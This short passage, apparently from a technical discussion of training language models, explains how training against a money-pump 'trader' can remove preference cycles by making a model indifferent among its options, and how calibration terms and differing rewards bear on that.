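Training against a trader could also make a model indifferent among all its options, and a calibration term can't prevent this. An indifferent model never pays to swap one option for another, so it avoids money pumps just as a model that answers 0.5 to everything avoids Dutch books. Training on known facts can move probabilities away from 0.5, and different rewards for the options can similarly keep the model from becoming indifferent. But if a grader scores three writing styles alike, training against a trader could remove a cycle of preferences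 among them by leaving the model with no preference at all.
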